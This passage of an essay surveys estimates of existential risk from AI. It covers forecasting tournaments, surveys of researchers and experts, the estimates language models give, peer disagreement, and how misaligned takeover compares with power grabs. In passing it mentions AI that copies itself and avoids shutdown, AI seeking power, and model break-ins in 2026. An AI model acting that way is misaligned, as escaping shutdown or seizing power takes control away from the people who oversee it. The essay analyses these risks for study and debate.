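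The low estimates also depended on an expectation of slow progress. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When 78 superforecasters re-estimated the risk in a post-tournament survey, assuming AGI would arrive by then, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

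Superforecasters have since changed their minds about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expected it around 2047. The two surveys defined AGI differently and did not necessarily reach the same people. Still, a starting estimate of superforecasters' current view of extinction risk should probably be nearer 1% than 0.38%.

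Not all forecasters with strong records give low estimates. Samotsvety, a small team with such a record, put the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before the dangerous kind of AI. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between this estimate and the low estimates for extinction.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

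By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
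| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models improve all four results, so they are more like one surprise than four. Together they are moderate evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, and they weaken any low estimate of risk that depends on AI advancing slowly.

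Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks is only weak evidence about what advanced AI would do, because someone could have predicted every benchmark score and still believed that AI killing everyone is close to impossible. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both groups also made mistakes in other fields. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't favour either the worried or the unworried.

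Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

Forecasters have done better on some other AI questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

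### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and tried to find out why. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

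The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI rules permanently over a large, well-fed population would not count. The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

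Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

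An alarming finding can widen such a gap even when it raises both estimates. Suppose a concerned person who puts the risk at 20% thinks METR has a 60% chance of finding these abilities, and would move to 24% if it did and 14% if it did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks the chance is 10%, and would move to 0.3% if METR found them and 0.1% if it did not. Each person's current estimate is the probability-weighted average of their two possible later ones. If METR finds the abilities, the sceptic's estimate more than doubles, but the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 24. If METR does not find them, the gap shrinks to about 14 points.

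The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. The break-ins of 2026 are only a partial demonstration, since the models were not seeking lasting power. Short-term economic effects, though often discussed, were poor cruxes.

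The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The question covers much milder outcomes than extinction, which partly explains these figures. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who came to expect that change in 2045 would have to explain why the dangers would still take centuries to arrive.

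### The survey of AI researchers

The largest of these surveys reached people who had not volunteered for months of debate. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Each researcher answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

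| Cause and deadline | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's 3%, which covers extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, says the survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment. Some respondents' written comments suggest they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction.

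The estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the means differ by more than chance would usually produce between random groups of this size. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

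The researchers' forecasts of progress also depended on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their forecast for every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2116.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the 5% median was not caused by worried researchers being overrepresented, though it doesn't show how the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

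Self-selection can have a far larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Two years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

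### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It surveys them roughly every month for three years, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported early results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famously hard problems in mathematics. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median alone leaves out a lot.

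In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

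| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of any such catastrophe by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

These are conditional probabilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and treats every other future as slow, would put the overall risk by 2100 at

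0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

The panel's forecasts don't give a simple weight for each scenario. The corrected version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that an earlier question about the scenarios asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement, rather than asking directly for their own probabilities.

The shares are hard to interpret because panellists disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would soon play a part in nearly every catastrophe, while others treated nuclear war and natural pandemics as separate. Two panellists who expected the same nuclear war could therefore attribute it to different causes.

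The panel's 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for nearly the same event, even though AI has since advanced faster than most of those experts expected. The most likely explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of people, so it helps to specify the group when citing expert estimates.

The panel also forecast smaller disasters of the kind Harford recommended. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, though this forecast is relevant only to the early steps of an AI-enabled power grab.

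### Spread and wording

Medians hide how much the members of each group disagree. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. A few people answered exactly zero. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is far below Carlsmith's 5%, but it would not have been among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between one in 1,000 and near certainty.

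A range of eleven orders of magnitude overstates the practical disagreement, because much of it lies among tiny probabilities. Moving from one in a trillion to one in a million multiplies the risk by a million but adds only 0.0001 percentage points. The difference between one in a million and 10% matters far more for most decisions. Because that difference is so large, the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is the middle of a wide range rather than a shared opinion.

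Wording can change answers almost as much. In a separate test, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Other people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was one in 30 million.

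The test changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered more. People rarely think of percentages below 1%, which could have raised the answers given as percentages, while mentioning lightning deaths could have lowered answers by prompting comparison with very rare events. It isn't clear that either answer reflects the public's real opinion, and many people may not have had one before they were asked.

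Grace doubts that experts are equally suggestible. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but wanted a round number would write 0% or 1%, and would have little reason to write 5%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher answers. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's median, but repeating the test on experts would be better evidence. The tournament's experts may have been anchored too, since their briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

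### Agreement among language models

AI systems gave the narrowest range of estimates. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of Grace's three questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question.

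Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates. Estimates did rise with the price of the model, from a typical answer of 7% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. When the models chose a main cause from a list of four, they picked loss of control over AI 88% of the time. The list had no separate entry for power grabs or gradual disempowerment, so this result is weak evidence about how those pathways compare.

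Kauk warns that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how models answer contentious questions. A model trained on many reports of 5%, 10% and 20% might answer about 10% without assessing the risk.

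Agreement is strong evidence only when people could easily have made different mistakes. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With no correlation, 241 models would count as 241. With a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure that may well be too low, they would count as about two. The formula applies equally to people. At the same correlation, the tournament's 30 AI experts would also count as about two.

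## How far to trust one's own reasoning and how far to defer

Someone who works through Carlsmith's argument and estimates a 20% chance of existential catastrophe will soon learn that other capable people read the same argument and estimated less than 1%. Either they or the reader may have missed something. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

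### Disagreement between equals

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right about equally often when they disagreed. Neither is more tired or drunk than usual. Christensen thinks each friend should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Similarly, if two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate. Philosophers call this conciliating.

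Adam Elga uses a horse race to defend giving a peer's judgment the same weight as one's own. Suppose two equally good judges often disagree about which horse won, and one of them feels entitled to be 70% sure of being right each time. After a hundred disagreements, that judge would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that the other judge was worse, without having checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd. He thinks people should give themselves the same chance of being right that they would have given before they considered the question. They can still reject a ridiculous answer. If a friend says that each share of a bill is $450, and the whole bill was less than that, the friend is probably wrong. Before doing the sum, anyone would have predicted that a friend who gave such an answer would probably be wrong.

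Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were judging. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof that several colleagues independently declare unsound. She should become less confident, because people can make mistakes without noticing. But a valid proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to see that it works doesn't cancel that evidence. Kelly had earlier doubted that a peer's dissent should matter much to someone who had judged the evidence correctly. He now thinks both the evidence and the opinions count, and the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh almost anything else.

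Kelly's position is plausible but hard to apply to AI. Soares and Carlsmith each think they have read the evidence correctly. If one of them has, Kelly would let him revise his estimate less, but neither can tell which of them it is. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can do that with an estimated 40% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of all human power, so both men have less reason to keep their original estimates.

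Elga accepts that people often have no reason to treat an opponent as a peer. Two friends who disagree about abortion may also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so they have no shared basis for judging who is more reliable. This exception is convenient, since it lets people discount whoever disagrees with them most. It also fits the AI dispute only partly, because the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed about how capable AI would probably become by 2100. Elga thinks people who agree on that much should often give each other's views significant weight.

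Another problem for conciliating is that many philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem bound to move towards rejecting it too. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that people should move towards their opponents' views on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen said in an interview with *3:16 AM* that his colleagues' dissent had made him significantly less confident in conciliating, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than he ought to be.

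### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any one peer, and less than an expert's. Lewis imagines two equally good judges, one who gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and one who gives 40%. An outsider who knows only this would best guess 60%. Unlike the outsider, the judges have seen the leaves, but their numbers already reflect that evidence, so a judge who moves from 60% back towards 80% is counting the same reasons twice. Averaging also reduces random errors. With ten independent judges, the typical error of the average is about a third of one judge's.

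Lewis is especially suspicious of knock-down arguments. A student who has just learned the argument that a minimum wage must destroy jobs should notice that economists know it too and still disagree about minimum wages. Someone who thinks an off switch eliminates AI risk is in much the same position, because the people who worry about AI already know about off switches. Lewis also asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased why they would be any less biased themselves.

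Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in the same year. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the question itself and some on learning who tends to be right. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became more reluctant to disagree with her. Yudkowsky had the better reputation at the time, so deferring to the person with the better reputation would not have helped.

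His main objection is that modesty discards information. It requires someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them to see themselves only as "a person who trusts their own reasoning", a group that includes every crank. On that basis, he argues, a real superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, because everyone so far who has believed they were vastly cleverer than any human has been wrong. He adds that modest people should also believe in God, because most of humanity does.

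Lewis gives God's existence a probability of about 10%. He discounts the billions of believers because most didn't reach their belief independently, and he gives more weight to better-informed groups, which tend to be more sceptical. He also gives more weight to people with a proven record. The remaining dispute is largely factual and concerns how often people are right when they think they have caught the experts in a mistake. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, while Yudkowsky says he has not seen modest people do better than others, but neither gives a count. A reasonable compromise is to give people extra weight only on the kind of question they have got right before. Someone who foresaw the recent progress in AI deserves a hearing about future progress, but that record is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether AI will seek power.

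### Who counts as a peer

Lewis's usual advice is to find the relevant experts and believe whatever they agree on. He admits that it can be hard to tell who they are. In the early 1940s, someone might have asked whether explosives would soon become thousands of times more powerful. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, but the physicists building the atomic bomb would have said yes.

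It is also hard to know whom to defer to on AI risk. Superforecasters have strong records, but mostly on short-term questions. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral researcher who studies the subject, describes other candidates. Safety researchers know the arguments well, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Other AI researchers understand the technology, but some plainly haven't considered the arguments they reject. The doctoral researcher's own view kept changing with whatever they had last read. They put the chance of permanent catastrophe, given human-level AI, somewhere between 0.1% and 95%.

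Lewis suggests using one's own judgement to work out what a question depends on, then deferring to others on each part. AI engineers are a good source on how capable systems will become, and people who run alignment experiments are a good source on how well training works. Historians and officials know more about how governments respond to disasters. This approach would suit Carlsmith's argument, which is already divided into parts. But no group has expertise in how a trillion-dollar AI failure would develop, so deferring can't supply the number for that part.

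The doctoral researcher also looks for claims that sceptics accept even though they help the other side, because such claims are more likely to be true. The researcher found that many sceptics accept a lot of the case for worrying.

Counting how many people hold an opinion is misleading if they all got it from the same source. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. The two groups had heard the arguments from different teachers. Kelly concludes that if a student believes something because a teacher does, the student's belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. For similar reasons, learning that another person at MIRI agrees with Yudkowsky would barely change the doctoral researcher's view. The same reasoning applies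 to a hundred engineers who all repeat one famous sceptic's opinion.

The discount can make a large difference. Suppose someone's own reading of the arguments gives 20%, and nine peers all say 1%. Counting everyone equally gives

(20% + 9 × 1%) / 10 = 2.9%.

But if the nine have influenced one another so much that they are worth only two independent opinions, the result is

(20% + 2 × 1%) / 3 ≈ 7.3%.

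### Selection of arguments and people

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, distrusts very high estimates partly because of how people encounter the arguments. A small, able community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, and he sees no community that has put as much effort into the case against it. People who think the case is nonsense usually work on something else. A newcomer who raises an objection therefore meets someone with a reply ready, and may lose the argument even if a few years of work could have made the objection a good one.

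One of Sempere's teammates compared this to debating a professional defender of Christianity, who will have an answer to every standard objection. The teammate added that defenders of evolution, who are right, have the same advantage over creationists. So the imbalance doesn't show that the case for AI risk is false, but it does make winning debates weaker evidence than it feels. The imbalance has also shrunk, since Thorstad, Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor have all developed objections at length.

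Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that rely on imprecise concepts. His example is the argument that a land tax can't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can make more land. But someone has to estimate what the land would be worth without its buildings, and mistakes in that estimate could distort decisions after all. "Goals" and "power" may be just as imprecise when applied to AI. Many of the original arguments were made before modern language models, about quite different systems. An argument may also be right about an arbitrarily intelligent AI and still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

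Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10% and thought that estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably mistaken. His doubts are good reasons to trust the argument less. But as with any unsound argument, what to believe instead depends on the probability one would assign without it, and his doubts don't show that this probability is low.

Selection affects sceptics too. An AI researcher who finds the arguments for AI risk convincing may move into safety work, which leaves the rest of the field more sceptical even though nobody else has changed their mind. People who think a technology could kill everyone are also less likely to take or keep a job building it, as Coxon's resignation illustrates. One reader of Carlsmith's report suspected that people who gave estimates around 3% were protecting their credibility by sounding moderate, and that safety researchers at around 30%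 had chosen their field because they were worried.

Suppose 100 people read the arguments, and 20 of them put the probability of catastrophe at 20% while the other 80 put it at 2%. If the 20 become safety researchers, a survey of safety researchers will give 20% and a survey of everyone else will give 2%. The average for all 100 readers is 5.6%, which is the best of the three figures if chance alone explains why some found the arguments more convincing. The 20% estimate deserves more weight if the 20 understood the arguments better, and less if they were just easier to alarm.

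Nobody has a good way to tell these cases apart. In the discussion of *But have they engaged with the arguments*, one reader concluded that arguments can therefore provide only very limited evidence. Another had seen some critics address most of the real points but still thought none had shown the danger to be small. Reading the best critics is a better test than counting how many people on each side have read the arguments, though it doesn't remove the selection effect.

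### Reporting two numbers

Someone who decides to defer partly can combine their own impression with other people's. Suppose their direct reading of the arguments gives 20%, the people they respect say 1%, and they put 60% of the weight on themselves. Their all-things-considered estimate is

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 1% = 12.4%.

The 60% weight is itself a judgement about who is more reliable. The averaging rule also matters, since the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would give about 6.5%.

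If this person publishes only the 12.4%, others can easily misuse it. Suppose a sceptic publishes a direct impression of 1%, and a newcomer averages the two published numbers. The newcomer gets 6.7%, although the two direct impressions average 10.5%. The sceptic's opinion gets 70% of the weight because it counts twice, once in the sceptic's own number and again in the 12.4%. If the sceptic had used the same 60% rule and published 8.6%, the average would have been 10.5%. But 12.4% and 8.6% look close, so readers would probably not realise that one person's direct impression was twenty times the other's.

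The distortion can be much worse in a group with a leader. Suppose a famous researcher says 10%. Nine colleagues have direct impressions of 2%, but each gives the researcher's estimate three-quarters of the weight and so reports 8%. The ten published estimates average 8.2%, while the direct impressions average 2.8%. An outsider would see ten experts in close agreement and would overestimate how strong nine of them had found the arguments.

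Deference can also slow a group's learning. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time. Each guess combined the person's own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more heavily people deferred to that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

Lewis therefore recommends publishing the direct impression and usually keeping the all-things-considered estimate for one's own decisions. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories as a researcher but thinks that as dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour. Likewise, an AI researcher could spend a career on a danger that seems 20% likely to them but make personal plans based on an all-things-considered estimate of 12.4%.

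A minister who surveys twenty experts should ask for their direct impressions and combine them afterwards, but a minister with time for only one adviser needs that adviser's all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's views into account. Nobody can tell from most lists of famous people's P(doom)s how much of the apparent agreement comes from people listening to one another.

### Resilience

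Two people can have the same all-things-considered estimate, like Lohn's two experts at 25%, but one estimate can be more resilient, meaning that a new argument would change it less. Someone who has studied the subject for years may expect nothing they read next to move their 5% by more than a percentage point, while someone who settled on 5% last week might move to 0.5% or 9.5% after one good paper.

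If two people both consider an event 5% likely and must bet today, each should pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, even if one person's estimate is more resilient than the other's. Similarly, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 3 units would prevent it. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 units, so both people should buy the safeguard if they must decide today. But resilience does affect whether they should pay for research before deciding.

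Now suppose a study could report before they have to decide. It would move the first person to either 4% or 6%, and they would buy the safeguard in both cases, so the study is worth nothing to them. The second person thinks it equally likely to move them to 0.5% or 9.5%. At 0.5% they would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 0.5 units, and at 9.5% they would pay the 3 units. Their expected cost with the study is

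0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75,

compared with 3 units without it. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.25 units for the study. If the danger might arrive before the results do, the study is worth less, and buying the safeguard immediately may be better.

A resilient estimate is not necessarily accurate, because someone may be hard to move either after considering all the evidence or after they have stopped listening. To help tell which, one can ask what would change their mind and by how much, as the adversarial collaboration did when it looked for cruxes.

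### Lower bounds

Some people convey how resilient their estimate is by stating how low it could reasonably go. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave the probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arriving within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This most naturally means that more evidence might well take him below 10% but was very unlikely to take him below 1%. His estimate was about when AI would arrive, but people can describe the risk of catastrophe the same way.

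Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who co-wrote *The Problem*, objected that readers never learn what the writer thinks. Karnofsky's statement could have come from someone whose best guess was 12% or someone whose best guess was 60%. Bensinger accepted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may be all a particular decision requires. But he thought readers would remember the lowest number, and that if many careful people wrote this way, the public would badly underestimate how worried they were. He compared this to experts playing down their fears early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

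Bensinger had a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. He believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10% to existential catastrophe from unsolved technical problems alone. Another reader doubted this and offered to bet against it. Bensinger argued that if 80,000 Hours thought the specialists were wrong, it should have told its readers, and that if it was unsure, it should have given a wider range rather than a lower one.

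Carlsmith replied that selection effects make safety researchers a less authoritative group than the climate scientists who advise governments. He also warned that people can exaggerate a risk to be cautious, just as they can understate it to sound sensible. His report avoided most of Bensinger's objection by giving a best guess of 5% and a range from 0.1% to 40%.

Lower bounds are most misleading when someone averages them as if they were estimates. Suppose three researchers' best guesses are 5%, 15% and 40%, but they publish only that the risk is at least 1%, 5% and 10%, respectively. Their best guesses average 20%, while a journalist who averaged the published figures would report about 5%.

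## Which pathway ranks first, and how sure anyone can be

Someone choosing a career or a grant needs more than probabilities to decide which pathway to work on first. Since 2020, three groups have asked specialists to compare the dangers of AI. The groups used different lists of dangers and asked different questions, and the answers don't give a clear ranking.

### Three surveys

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were:

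- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence
- AI worsens a war between humans
- someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war

All five had medians between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" came top at 20%.

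Few respondents thought the five scenarios were equally likely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, and 64% of respondents gave at most 10% to three or more scenarios. The medians were close because people disagreed about which scenario was most likely. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

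The near tie also depends on how Clarke and colleagues divided the risks into scenarios. The first three all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. Misaligned AI therefore ranks well ahead as a single category, but splitting it into three removes that lead. The survey did not list power grabs or gradual disempowerment as separate scenarios.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an AI catastrophe broadly enough to include a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented, and acknowledged that respondents may not have read the definition that way. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT by two years.

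The 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information, which Scribner charted, comes from a much larger study. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. These five risks had the highest average severity, assuming that nobody took new precautions:

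| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

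The severity scores are almost identical, and their confidence intervals overlap. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so two scores may differ because different people gave them. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

These numbers aren't a ranking of existential pathways. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which need not be existential, and the categories don't match the pathways one to one. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both misuse and misalignment, while competition could contribute to any of the four pathways. Misalignment had its own entry, at about 17%, very close to the figure for centralisation of power. With practical, affordable precautions, the experts expected misalignment to fall to 9% and centralisation of power to 11%, but that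 gap is far too small to settle the order.

In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), but they didn't divide their probabilities among pathways.

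AI-enabled human takeover, which includes permanent authoritarian rule, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 people wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. This slight lean towards less work came almost entirely from people who thought AGI would probably arrive after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, and estimated that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Prominent figures had also circulated memos urging more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Both could be right, since people who already agreed with the memos would have voted for them.

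The critic also thought the question was unclear. Some attendees may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could have voted to cut work on misaligned takeover to make room for other work, while still considering takeover the greatest danger. The −0.14 is therefore very weak evidence about which pathway is most probable.

### Four things to rank

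People can rank pathways by how likely they are, how bad they would be, how few people work on them, or how much one more person would achieve. These can give different orders. The following numbers are invented, except that the headcounts roughly match estimates by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice:

| | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 3% |
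| Share of the future's value lost if it happens | 90% | 60% |
| Expected loss | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| People working on it | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected loss per person working on it | 0.0045% | 0.036% |

Takeover is more likely and worse, but power grabs are far more neglected. The last row is a guide to what one more person could achieve if each doubling of the workforce removes the same fraction of the danger. By that measure, a newcomer would do eight times as much good working on power grabs as on takeover. The advantage would disappear once 400 people were working on power grabs, if takeover still had 1,000. Someone could therefore think takeover deserves most of the field's effort and still want the next 350 recruits to work on power grabs.

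The advantage also depends on newcomers being equally effective in both fields. If a person working on power grabs achieved only a tenth as much because nobody yet knew what would help, their figure would fall to 0.0036%, and takeover would rank first again. Hadshar (2025) says in *Extreme power concentration* that the field is so young that it is hard to tell what works. She thinks most people should keep the danger in mind for now instead of working on it directly, because bad plans could backfire, but that direct work is probably the best option for anyone well placed to help.

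In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, but calls the three "nearly tied". The ranking combines the size of each problem, how neglected it is and how easy it would be to solve. The organisation admits in *Our list of the most pressing world problems* that the exact order is almost certainly wrong somewhere.

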